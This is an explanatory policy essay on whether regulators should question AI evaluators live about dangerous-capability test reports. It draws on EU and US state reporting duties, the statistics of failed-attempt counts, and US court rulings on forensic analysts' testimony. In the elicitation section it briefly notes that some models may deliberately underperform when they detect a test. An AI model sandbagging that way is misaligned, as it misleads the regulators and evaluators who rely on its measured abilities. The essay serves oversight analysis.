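# Adversarial live examination of AI evaluation results submitted to regulators

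## What AI evaluation reports tell a regulator and what they leave out

An AI evaluation report describes tests run on an AI model and what its authors conclude from them about the model's abilities or safety. Developers of the most capable models write these reports before release, often as part of a longer document called a system card or model card. Outside evaluators, including companies and government institutes, also write them. Regulators are most interested in tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network on its own. The regulator usually has not watched the tests and must decide how far to believe the report.

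In an adversarial live examination, someone whose job is to find faults in a result would question the people who produced it, in real time and on the record. American courts do this with forensic scientists, and some older regulators hold hearings on food, reactors and medicines. Whether AI regulators should follow them depends first on what a written report can convey, which in turn depends on how people produce it.

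### From model to reported score

The evaluation pipeline is everything that turns a model into a reported score, starting with the choice of tasks. Nobody can test directly whether a model helps someone release a pathogen, so evaluators use a stand-in, such as questions about laboratory protocols, which may not measure the ability they are concerned about. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises outside reviewers to check whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology, and whether a hacking exercise tests skill at real attacks or at solving puzzles.

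Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a test. A model given one plain prompt and no tools may fail at something it can do with a better prompt, more computing time or some extra training. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can be mistaken for inability. Some models may underperform on purpose when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

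The evaluators then run the model on each task, usually several times, because the same prompt does not always produce the same answer. A grader (a person, a program or another AI model) decides whether each attempt succeeded. Afterwards, the evaluators exclude some runs because the software crashed or a task turned out to be broken. Such exclusions are common and often right, but someone has to decide whether a run that stopped halfway was a crash or a failure, and that decision can change the result even if nobody lies.

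The analysis turns the remaining results into a success rate, a margin of error and perhaps a comparison with earlier models or human experts. Finally, someone decides what to claim. The claim may go beyond a measurement, such as "The model solved 4% of the tasks", to a judgement about that measurement, such as "The model gives a novice no meaningful help". The people who make this judgement may not be the people who ran the tests.

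How much of this an outsider can check depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access to the model itself. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system, including the ability to train it further. The authors combine these depths with the information a developer hands over to define three levels:

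- AL1: black-box access and minimal information, perhaps enough for a minor update.
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information, for releases with a large jump in ability.
- AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that hangs on the result.

The time evaluators get with a model matters as much. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Access may be improving, since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that tensions over publishing the findings have already followed.

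### Who owes which report to whom in late 2026

The fullest reporting duty now in force comes from the EU. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks, describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good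 faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The regulator may therefore not see the evidence until the day of release or later.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless an early search finds nobody suitable or the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that meets the code's conditions for a reference model. Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations.

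Signing is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories receive a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. Under the code itself, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) put the start of enforcement, including demands for information and access to models, a year later.

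California's duty is also in force, but it requires less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer separately sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

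SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception would probably protect a company that ran a weak test, reasonably believed the result and reported it honestly, even though the regulator would still have a wrong answer.

Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing statements that identify themselves and their contacts. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the annual outside audit begins on 1 January 2028 and is the first that any state has required of such companies. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send it to the state's emergency management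 agency and attorney general. The auditor sees more than these offices do. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, let the developer restrict note-taking and require the auditor to review materials on its premises. That version also required the lead auditor's signature and a list of everyone involved, so a regulator would know whom to ask.

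But the Illinois audit concerns compliance: the auditor reports whether the developer substantially met its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls work. A developer whose grader overlooks a model's successes could still pass, provided it had followed its published procedures.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, without requiring audits. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria and states that no developer has to engage an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards would be relevant evidence but not conclusive. Kalkar and colleagues also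 describe a pilot in Connecticut with up to five IVOs, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, that would require assessment by licensed IVOs every six months.

### An invented report: 300 attempts and no successes

To see what an evaluation report tells a regulator, suppose a developer tests whether its model can take over a simulated industrial control network without human help, and writes that the model failed in all 300 attempts.

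Suppose the model's true chance of success on any attempt is p. It then fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails 300 independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sheet would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that excluding a 1% success rate at the 5% significance level takes 299 trials with no successes. A model with a success rate above 1% would therefore be unlikely to fail all 299.

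This result is informative, but less so than "failed every time" suggests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful. The method stops being useful for much rarer harms. By Kaur's figures, for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials in which the harm never occurs cannot halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than one half as large.

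The 1% figure also assumes that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that the 300 were all the attempts made, that the grader recognised every success, and that the test resembled what a real attacker would do. The last assumption matters because, as Kaur stresses, the measured rate depends on the elicitation, scoring rule, threat and sampling as well as the model. Changing the scoring rule, for example, can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

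Independence is the easiest of these to get wrong. If the 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 variants of the task, and the model either can or cannot do a given variant, the developer has closer to 30 independent observations. The bound is then about 9.5%. A careful report would give this breakdown so that a reader could recalculate the bound, but other faults can't be detected from the report.

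**Discarded runs.** Suppose the team made 320 attempts and discarded 20 as software crashes, but two of those 20 were actually successes. The claim "failed every time" is then false, and the upper bound roughly doubles, to 2%. A reader who sees only the 300 reported attempts has no reason to ask about the other 20.

Correcting the arithmetic does not fix **weak elicitation**. A failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that the same procedure would have succeeded on a dangerous model. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then gives about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from a passive test aimed at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the campaign would have failed against both models, 300 failures give no evidence. The European code requires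 developers to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they have in mind. A report can list the prompts and tools, but a regulator cannot easily tell from a list how hard the team tried, or which promising approach it abandoned when the deadline came.

**Grader errors.** If the grader detects only half of all successes, the bound on the true rate again doubles to about 2%. A few sample transcripts are unlikely to reveal such errors. If the grader marked six real successes as failures, a random sample of five of the 300 transcripts would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

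A report's conclusion may be edited between the draft and the final version. An evaluator's draft might read "we could not rule out this ability with the time available", and the final version "we found no evidence of this ability". Both sentences are true. Treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence is a common flaw in safety reasoning, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and an alert reader may notice it but will not learn who changed the sentence or whether the evaluator objected.

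### Live examination and its alternatives

A regulator with doubts about the 300 attempts can investigate in several ways, mostly without questioning anyone. In document review, specialists read the report, and perhaps the raw record behind it (the logs, transcripts, list of runs and notes), and judge whether the conclusions follow, which can expose a bad inference. But documents show how people meant a system to work, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that a review of methods cannot catch errors that emerge only when the tests run.

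Repeat testing does catch such errors, but it needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a good deal of money. If the original elicitation was weak, a second team that repeats it faithfully will get the same false reassurance. In an inspection, the regulator's staff visit the developer and look at its systems and records, which is probably the best way to find 20 missing runs if they know to count. An expert panel pools the judgement of several specialists. Its members may well talk to the evaluators, but the regulator gets the panel's opinion, and no member is necessarily assigned to attack the result.

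In a live examination, an examiner questions the people who made the choices behind the evaluation and can base each question on the previous answer. If an evaluator says some runs were dropped because they crashed, the examiner can ask who decided they were crashes and whether that person had seen the transcripts. In a written exchange, a company can spend a week polishing its reply to the first question, and the regulator may never think of the later ones. However, live examination produces testimony and no new measurements. An evaluator who is honestly mistaken will answer with confidence, as will a good liar, and an examiner without the raw record may be unable to tell either from someone who is right. Live examination therefore needs document review to support it, and often a repeat test afterwards.

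Adversarial live examination is modelled on cross-examination. After a witness testifies for one side in a trial, the other side's lawyer questions the witness under oath, in front of the judge or jury who will decide the case. The questions test whether the witness did and saw what the testimony claims, whether the method was sound, whether the witness has a reason to slant the answer, and what the testimony left out. In the United States, the Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them, and the Supreme Court has applied it to laboratory reports. The clause applies only to criminal prosecutions, so a regulator assessing a report on an AI model can learn from these cases but isn't bound by them. In a drug trial, the state submits the laboratory report and the accused has every reason to attack it. In AI regulation, the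 developer under scrutiny submits a report in its own favour, and unless the regulator appoints a challenger, there may be nobody who wants to find it wrong.

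## Melendez-Diaz: laboratory certificates without the analyst

The American rule that a laboratory analyst must face questions in court comes from *Crawford v. Washington*, a 2004 U.S. Supreme Court case that did not involve laboratory evidence. Michael Crawford stabbed a man who had allegedly tried to rape Crawford's wife, Sylvia. At his trial in Washington State, prosecutors played the jury her recorded statement to the police, and Crawford never had the chance to cross-examine her. The state's supreme court upheld his conviction because it found her statement reliable. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a finding of reliability was enough to admit the statement without cross-examination.

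For 24 years before *Crawford*, *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980) allowed a judge to let the jury hear an absent witness's statement if it fell within a well-established exception to the hearsay rule or had "particularized guarantees of trustworthiness". Judges read the statement, considered where it came from and decided whether to trust it, much as an AI regulator does today with an evaluation report. In *Crawford* the justices abandoned this test. According to *Confrontation*, Justia's annotated guide to the Confrontation Clause, they found reliability an "amorphous" and "manipulable" idea. According to a summary of the decision published by the West Virginia Judiciary (2024), they also objected that *Roberts* let jurors hear untested evidence based on "a mere judicial determination of reliability".

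Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the Confrontation Clause exists to make evidence reliable, but he read it as requiring a particular method, "testing in the crucible of cross-examination". He compared skipping cross-examination because testimony is obviously reliable to skipping the jury because a defendant is obviously guilty. Since *Crawford*, prosecutors cannot use a testimonial statement (roughly, one made to serve as evidence) unless its author appears at the trial, or is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

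### Three certificates from a Massachusetts laboratory

Five years later the Court applied this rule to laboratory certificates. Boston police had arrested Luis Melendez-Diaz and two other men in 2001, after a tip about a Kmart employee. They found four bags on the employee and 19 smaller ones hidden in the police car that took the three men to the station. A state laboratory tested the contents, and six days later its analysts swore to three "certificates of analysis" before a notary. The analysts gave the weight of the bags and wrote: "The substance was found to contain: Cocaine." The prosecution put the certificates in evidence without testimony from any analyst, and the jury convicted Melendez-Diaz.

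In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to reverse. Scalia again wrote for the majority. He considered a certificate sworn for use at trial to be an affidavit despite its name, and the analyst who signed it to be a witness against the defendant. Justice Clarence Thomas joined him but took the narrower view that the Confrontation Clause covers only formal documents such as affidavits and depositions.

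Scalia wrote that Melendez-Diaz did not know at trial which tests the analysts had run, whether those tests were routine, or whether reading the results took judgement or skills that the analysts may have lacked. The justices never learned exactly which tests the laboratory had used.

Massachusetts argued that confrontation makes sense for witnesses to past events, whose accounts are open to distortion, but has little point for "neutral, scientific testing". Scalia replied that this argument repeated the reasoning of *Roberts*. He also doubted that the testing was neutral. A National Academy of Sciences report had just found that law enforcement agencies run most forensic laboratories, and that analysts, who often have to answer a question in a particular case, sometimes "face pressure to sacrifice appropriate methodology for the sake of expediency". Some analysts had reported the results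 of tests they never performed, a practice known as drylabbing. A study of overturned convictions found that invalid forensic testimony had contributed to 60% of them. Even honest drug analysis takes judgement. A legal treatise Scalia cited lists four critical errors analysts can make in interpreting one of the most common tests.

Scalia argued that a dishonest analyst might back down under oath in open court, and that the prospect of questioning would discourage fraud. Cross-examination could also reveal an analyst's poor training or bad judgement. The ruling did not deter Annie Dookhan, a Massachusetts state chemist who went on falsifying drug results after it.

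All this is good evidence that forensic laboratories make mistakes, but much weaker evidence that cross-examination finds them. Scalia gave no figures on how often it does, and he did not need them, because the defendant has a right to confront the witness whether or not it does any good. He conceded that there may be other ways to check a forensic test, in some cases better ones, and wrote that the Court would reach the same conclusion if every analyst had the scientific skill of Marie Curie. *Melendez-Diaz* is therefore not proof that live questioning exposes bad laboratory work.

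A longer certificate could also have supplied much of what these certificates left out. In Melendez-Diaz, nobody outside the laboratory knew which tests it had run. That would not recur with an AI developer that follows the European code, because the developer must already describe its tasks, scoring and elicitation to the regulator.

The majority's treatment of business records is more useful for thinking about AI. Prosecutors generally don't have to call the people who wrote the records an organization keeps to run its own affairs. This exemption doesn't cover documents prepared to prove a fact at trial, even if they are produced routinely. By analogy, a developer's raw logs would count as ordinary business records, and its Model Report to the AI Office would correspond to the laboratory certificate.

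### Kennedy's dissent: who is the analyst, and what would they add?

Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting for himself and three colleagues, began with a practical difficulty. The majority required "the analyst" to appear, but he counted four people behind a routine drug test:

- One person prepares the sample, puts it in the machine and takes out the printout.
- Another interprets the printout, perhaps by comparing it with published graphs of known drugs.
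- A third, perhaps an outside contractor, has calibrated the machine.
- The laboratory's director certifies that everyone followed the procedures.

Each of the four people involved in a test can introduce an error. Kennedy thought that honest mistakes were most likely in interpreting the results, but that the director was arguably the best person to ask about departures from procedure or earlier trouble with a particular analyst. He argued that requiring all four to testify would all but ban scientific tests from criminal trials. The majority answered that prosecutors need not call everyone who touched the evidence, that they may decide which steps are important enough to prove, and that routine maintenance records may well be usable without a witness. But any testimony prosecutors introduce must be live if the defendant objects.

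This leaves the choice of witness largely to the side that wants the result believed. That may be tolerable when four people carry out a test. But an AI evaluation can involve a task designer, an engineer who tuned the prompts, a model that grades the answers, someone who decided which runs to exclude, and a manager who worded the conclusion. Kennedy's remarks about the interpreter and the director suggest a better approach, which is to let the examiner choose the witness based on the fault they suspect.

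He also objected that questioning an analyst achieves very little. An analyst runs hundreds or thousands of tests a year, will not remember this one, and is unlikely to retract a finding on seeing the defendant. In his view, someone who doubts the result should run a new test or hire an expert to explain the flaws in the old one. Melendez-Diaz had done neither, although the bags were in court and available to him, and he could have used pretrial discovery to ask for the laboratory's methods and the analysts' qualifications. He never argued that the powder was not cocaine, only that prosecutors had not shown he possessed or dealt in it.

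Kennedy's argument is stronger than the majority's for routine chemistry. The majority replied only that some tests, such as autopsies and breath tests, cannot be repeated, and that samples get lost or degrade. It is less clear which side is right for AI evaluations, because a faithful repeat has the same weaknesses in elicitation as the original. Kennedy's argument that analysts won't remember a particular test is also much weaker here, because a team that has spent weeks testing one model will remember it.

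### The workload forecast

Kennedy's remaining objection was cost. State courts recorded 362,850 felony drug convictions in 2004, about 95% of them through plea bargains, which he took to mean more than 18,000 drug trials in a year. He then worked out what this meant for particular laboratories. Philadelphia's district attorney prosecuted 25,000 drug crimes in 2007, and the city had 18 drug analysts. If 5% of those cases went to trial and each trial needed one analyst, the load would be

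25,000 × 0.05 ÷ 18 ≈ 69 trials per analyst per year.

Cleveland had 14,000 prosecutions and six analysts, two of them part-time, which worked out to 117 trials per analyst. Kennedy gave no figure per analyst for the FBI laboratory in Quantico, Virginia, but noted that its 500 employees ran more than a million tests a year for investigations across the country. An analyst, he wrote, would have to fly to an unfamiliar courthouse and wait there to "read aloud notes made months ago".

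These are predictions, and the Philadelphia and Cleveland figures came from a brief by the National District Attorneys Association, whose members had an interest in the outcome. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that prosecutors rely on a certificate in every trial, that defendants never accept the laboratory's identification of the drug in advance, and that every defendant demands the analyst. The majority called these assumptions "wildly unrealistic".

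Scalia also pointed out that nearly 95% of convictions come from guilty pleas, but this does not rebut Kennedy's city figures, which already excluded pleas. In the remaining cases, Scalia expected most defence lawyers to stipulate (formally agree) that the substance was cocaine, because an expert on the stand would only underline the point for the jury. Even Massachusetts district attorneys had given this view some support. They wrote in an earlier case that defendants almost always let the certificates in without objection, most likely because an analyst's testimony did not help them.

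He also relied on notice-and-demand rules. In their simplest form, the prosecution tells the defendant that it intends to use a written report, and the defendant has a set period to demand that the analyst testify. If the defendant makes no demand, the report is admitted without the analyst. A defendant in Georgia or Colorado had to object ten days before trial, and one in Illinois within seven days of receiving the report. Some states also required the defence to show good cause, or even to swear that it intended to cross-examine. The majority approved the simple form and did not rule on the stricter ones.

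Several states already gave defendants the right to confront the analyst, and Scalia saw no sign that this had disrupted their courts. In Ohio, one of those states, 14 forensic scientists made 123 appearances in drug cases in 2008, fewer than one a month each, according to Simple Justice's *Live Scientific Testimony Redux* (2009), a legal blog's account of the argument over costs. Kennedy was unpersuaded by Scalia's list because seven of the ten states had adopted the rule only after *Crawford*, so the disruption might still be coming, and five had limited the right in some way.

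He also thought that Scalia had misjudged the incentives. The defence gives up almost nothing by demanding that the analyst appear, and if the analyst is ill, delayed or busy in another court, the prosecution loses its evidence. A zealous lawyer will therefore make the demand every time, then offer to drop it in return for a lighter sentence.

### Virginia's old rule and *Briscoe*

Virginia became the best-documented test of these predictions, partly because its procedure was in doubt. The Supreme Court of Virginia explained that, under the state's old statute, a certificate was admissible if the analyst had attested it and the prosecution had filed it at least seven days before trial. A defendant who wanted to question the analyst could call them as a hostile witness during the defence case, at the state's expense. The court had upheld this procedure in 2008 in a group of cocaine appeals,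 including Mark Briscoe's.

Soon after *Melendez-Diaz*, the US Supreme Court agreed to hear *Briscoe v. Virginia*, and some observers wondered whether the justices wanted to soften their ruling. The state's solicitor general told The Washington Times (2009) that a state may require defendants to take steps to preserve their confrontation rights. The argument was reasonable, but the majority in *Melendez-Diaz* had already rejected the main part of it. If the analyst fails to appear, the prosecution loses its evidence when it was responsible for calling the analyst, but the certificate stands when the defendant was responsible. In January 2010 the justices disposed of *Briscoe* in a single sentence. According to Forensic Photoshop's *Confronting Science* (2010), that sentence sent the case back to Virginia's court for a ruling consistent with *Melendez-Diaz*.

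An AI regulator is in the same weak position as a Virginia defendant before 2009 if it can invite an evaluator to answer questions but must accept the report as it stands when the evaluator doesn't come.

Virginia's legislators acted before the outcome, passing a new notice-and-demand law in a special session in August 2009. *Prosecutors, analysts deal with Melendez-Diaz fallout* (Cooper, 2009) describes the law. The prosecution must give notice 28 days before trial, and the defendant then has 14 days to object. If the defendant objects, the prosecution must produce the analyst as part of its own case. Because they expected delays, the legislators also extended the speedy-trial deadline by 90 days for defendants in jail and 180 days for those on bail. The 28-day notice requirement remains in the Code of Virginia, under *Procedures for notifying accused of certificate of analysis; waiver;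 continuances*.

### What analyst testimony cost in Virginia

The figures below are the state laboratory's counts, published in the Virginia Forensic Science Board's *Forensic Science Board 2010 Annual Report* (2010) and added up here by quarter. They cover only the section that tests suspected drugs. The first row mostly covers the period before the ruling on 25 June 2009.

| Quarter | Subpoenas received | Court appearances | Times an analyst testified | Hours out of the laboratory |
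|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2009 | 486 | 30 | 12 | 62 |
| Jul–Sep 2009 | 3,339 | 444 | 121 | 1,237 |
| Oct–Dec 2009 | 2,332 | 328 | 88 | 871 |
| Jan–Mar 2010 | 2,450 | 287 | 101 | 856 |
| Apr–Jun 2010 | 2,424 | 317 | 94 | 901 |
| Jul–Sep 2010 | 2,385 | 275 | 76 | 707 |

In the 15 months after the ruling, drug analysts received 12,930 subpoenas. They went to court 1,651 times, about once for every eight subpoenas. They testified 480 times, about once for every 27 subpoenas, so about seven in ten trips to court ended without testimony.

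Even in the last quarter shown in the table, a year after the new law, analysts were spending more than ten times as many hours away from the laboratory as before the ruling. But the absolute burden was modest. The 4,572 hours come to about 305 a month, roughly the working time of two full-time analysts for the whole state. Analysts testified at a rate of 384 times a year, while Kennedy's method had predicted 1,250 for the city of Philadelphia, which has less than a fifth of Virginia's population.

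Most of the waste came from travelling and waiting. The drug section lost about nine and a half hours for each time an analyst testified. Brian Meinweiser, a supervisor at the Norfolk laboratory, told the Associated Press in 2019 that he typically spends 15 to 20 minutes on the stand and sometimes waits hours for his turn. Cooper reports a worse case from Roanoke. Between 1 September and 12 November 2009, drug analysts there received 13 subpoenas from the region's most distant localities. They spent 74 hours out of the office, drove 2,600 miles and testified twice, for a total of ten minutes, with no questions from the defence. The laboratory's deputy director supplied this example and presumably selected it deliberately, but the statewide figures show the same pattern.

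Later counts suggest the pattern lasted. Andrew Flusche's *Why Lab Techs Get Subpoeaned for Court*, a post on a Virginia lawyer's website, relays figures for the second quarter of 2012: 2,144 subpoenas, 208 cases in which the analyst had to appear, and 74 in which the analyst testified. According to the Associated Press's *Drug testing backlog delays cases, defendants linger in jail* (2019), the drug section received 7,360 subpoenas in 2017 and made just over 500 court appearances, which meant about 66 days away from the laboratory.

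The numbers used in argument were less reliable than these counts. Falls Church News-Press' *In Special Session* (2009), a legislator's column from August of that year, put the increase in subpoenas at more than 670% over the total for the entire previous year. The Board's figures approach that percentage only if one compares the drug section's July total with its average month that spring, which is a far smaller claim. The defence's estimate in the *Briscoe* litigation was too low. By Simple Justice's account, the defendants put the extra appearances at a little over 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's time. According to Cooper, time away across the whole laboratory rose from 350 hours in April 2009 to 1,207 in September and 1,002 in October. The extra hours in those two months alone exceeded the defendants' figure for a year.

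### Backlogs

The hours analysts spend in court matter more when cases are waiting for test results. On 1 October 2009, 1,300 drug cases were waiting and the average case took 18 days, according to the Virginia Forensic Science Board's *2009 Forensic Science Board Report* (2009). A year later, 1,534 cases were waiting and the average was 22 days. By October 2011, the Board reported 2,005 waiting cases and an average of 26 days.

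Testimony probably explains part of this growth. Between 2009 and 2010 the queue shrank in firearms, DNA, fingerprints, documents and trace evidence. It grew only in drugs and toxicology, two of the three sections that the Board named as most affected by the ruling. But the laboratory also faced budget cuts and had lost several toxicologists, so nobody can say how much of the growth testimony caused.

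Over a longer period, the link between defendants' right to question analysts and the laboratory's backlog looks weak. In May 2019 the drug backlog was 11,794 cases, and the average test took almost four months. Linda Jackson, the laboratory's director, mainly blamed the number of submissions, which had risen 27% between 2015 and 2018. The backlog later shrank, although defendants had the same right throughout. Jackson (2024) reported in *Department of Forensic Science Update* that 2,195 drug cases were waiting at the end of August 2024 and that the average test took 30 days, the laboratory's target.

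### Dropped cases, bargaining and video

Kennedy had warned that guilty defendants would go free on technicalities. Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers seek fix for tougher forensics rules* reported in August 2009 that courts had already thrown out some cases because of the demand for analysts. In Media Awareness Project's *Lab Analyst Decision Complicates Prosecutions*, a reposted news story, a prosecutor described a "triage" in which some marijuana cases went untested and were dismissed. Neither account includes a count of dismissed cases, and both date from the first weeks after the decision, when prosecutors were lobbying for new laws. A North Dakota prosecutor in the reposted story predicted that analysts would face round trips of 10 to 12 hours.

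The evidence on bargaining is better, since lawyers on both sides described it. Learned Barry, a Richmond prosecutor, told Cooper that defence lawyers seldom had substantive questions for the analysts and mostly wanted to see whether the technician could get to court on the day. Corinne Magee, a defence lawyer who said she routinely demanded analysts, found that the extra paperwork had made many prosecutors "more willing to work out cases". But Harvey Bryant, the chief prosecutor in Virginia Beach, described almost exactly what Scalia had predicted. He said that only a small minority of lawyers routinely asked for the analyst, because in drug cases the testimony tended to be "another nail in the coffin".

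The gap between 12,930 subpoenas and 480 occasions of testimony is consistent with Kennedy's account of bargaining. It is also consistent with lawyers objecting early to keep their options open, and cases then ending in pleas for other reasons. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a single, easily made demand can take up time in an analyst's schedule even if no one intends to question the analyst. In 2010 Virginia introduced a $50 charge, towards the cost of the appearance, for defendants who insist on the analyst and are then convicted.

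Deadlines can hurt defendants too. Magee pointed out that if a prosecutor sends the notice right after a drink-driving arrest, the 14 days may run out before the accused has hired a lawyer.

Video testimony could spare analysts the travel to court, but the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a briefing for legislators, raised legal doubts about it. The Supreme Court had allowed one-way video in child abuse cases where a judge found it necessary for the particular witness, but it had based some of its reasoning on *Roberts*, which had since been overruled. The commission also passed on a rough estimate that equipping every court in the state would cost $4–6 million, plus $2–3 million a year to run. Legislators authorized two-way video in 2010 anyway, though Code of Virginia's *§ 19.2-187* leaves each locality to decide whether to buy the equipment. In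 2019 the laboratory was still asking for its examiners to be allowed to testify remotely. In a survey of law-enforcement officials, lawyers and medical examiners, 68% were interested, but defence lawyers were more likely to say no. Elliott Bender, a defence lawyer, told the Associated Press that video sends "a weird signal to a jury".

### Which of these costs AI evaluators would face

Kennedy's main objection, caseload, does not apply to AI evaluations. He multiplies a small burden per case by an enormous number of cases. Virginia's drug section alone took in 28,403 submissions in fiscal 2024. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and the reporting laws target those companies. A regulator that examined the evaluators behind every major release would probably hold dozens of hearings a year.

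A regulator can also avoid much of the waiting, because it can fix a date and keep to it. Kennedy himself contrasted the Supreme Court, which schedules argument weeks or months ahead, with a busy trial court, where defendants plead guilty at the last minute and witnesses sit in the hallway.

Travel remains a burden, since the evaluators may work on a different continent from the regulator. But video testimony should remove most of that burden, because the Confrontation Clause does not apply to a regulator's hearing and there is no jury that might draw odd conclusions from a witness appearing on a screen.

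AI evaluation has the same shortage of qualified people. Virginia needed about ten months to train a new drug examiner, and every hour an examiner spent in a courthouse was an hour not spent testing. In AI, the people who can explain why a run was excluded, or how hard the team tried to elicit an ability, are likely to be the ones testing the next model, and they may be working against a release date. The European code treats 20 business days as enough for most outside evaluations, and a two-day hearing would take up a tenth of that. The people asking the questions need expertise too. If Barry was right that Virginia's defence lawyers seldom had substantive questions, one reason may be that few of them knew enough chemistry to come up with any.

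Preparation is likely to take more time in AI than it did in Virginia, so any estimate of the time an AI hearing requires has to start there. The hours in the table cover only time away from the laboratory. They exclude managing subpoenas and talking to the lawyers, which also take the department's scientists considerable time, according to the Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Civil Witness*. For a routine cocaine test, an analyst may need to do little more than reread a short file. Someone answering for an AI evaluation would have to review the list of runs, the discarded attempts, the grader's decisions and perhaps hundreds of transcripts, and the examiner would have to read much of the same material beforehand.

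Bargaining would take a different form in AI regulation than in a criminal trial. An examiner who works for the regulator has no client and no sentence to negotiate. But a week's delay to a major release could cost a developer a great deal of money, so someone could threaten a hearing to extract concessions unrelated to the test results. If rival companies could demand hearings, they would have a strong incentive to do so. Some American states required the defence to give a reason before it could summon an analyst. The Supreme Court left open whether the Constitution allows that in a criminal trial, but the Sixth Amendment would not prevent an AI regulator from adopting such a rule.

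## Bullcoming, Williams and Smith: who must answer for a test result

After *Melendez-Diaz*, a laboratory certificate needed a live witness, and the next dispute was over who that witness had to be. Analysts change jobs, fall ill or die between a test and a trial, and prosecutors would rather send a colleague than lose the evidence. A surrogate analyst is a witness who presents or vouches for a test that someone else carried out. The Supreme Court ruled on surrogates in 2011, 2012 and 2024. A regulator questioning AI evaluators would face the same problem, since the person who signs an evaluation report may not have run any of its tests.

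### Bullcoming: a colleague who had not watched the test

In August 2005 Donald Bullcoming rear-ended a pickup truck in Farmington, New Mexico. A state laboratory measured his blood alcohol at 0.21 grams per 100 millilitres, above the 0.16 threshold for aggravated drunk driving, and the analyst, Curtis Caylor, signed a certificate of the result. On the day of trial the prosecution announced that Caylor had just gone on unpaid leave, without saying why, and that it would call Gerasimos Razatos instead. Razatos worked at the same laboratory and knew the machine and the procedures, but he had neither watched nor reviewed Caylor's test. The jury convicted Bullcoming.

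New Mexico's highest court considered Razatos an adequate substitute because Caylor was a "mere scrivener" who had copied a number from a machine. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that Caylor had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that the sample number matched the one on the report, and that he had followed a set protocol. He had also indicated, by leaving the "remarks" section blank, that nothing had happened that might affect the result. Similarly, an AI evaluator who mentions no discarded runs in a report implies that there were none.

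Razatos could not confirm any of this. He conceded at trial that "you don't know unless you actually observe the analysis that someone else conducts" whether the analyst followed the protocol every time. He also did not know why Caylor was on leave. The reason might have been incompetence, dishonesty or something unrelated to the work, and Bullcoming's lawyer had nobody to ask about it.

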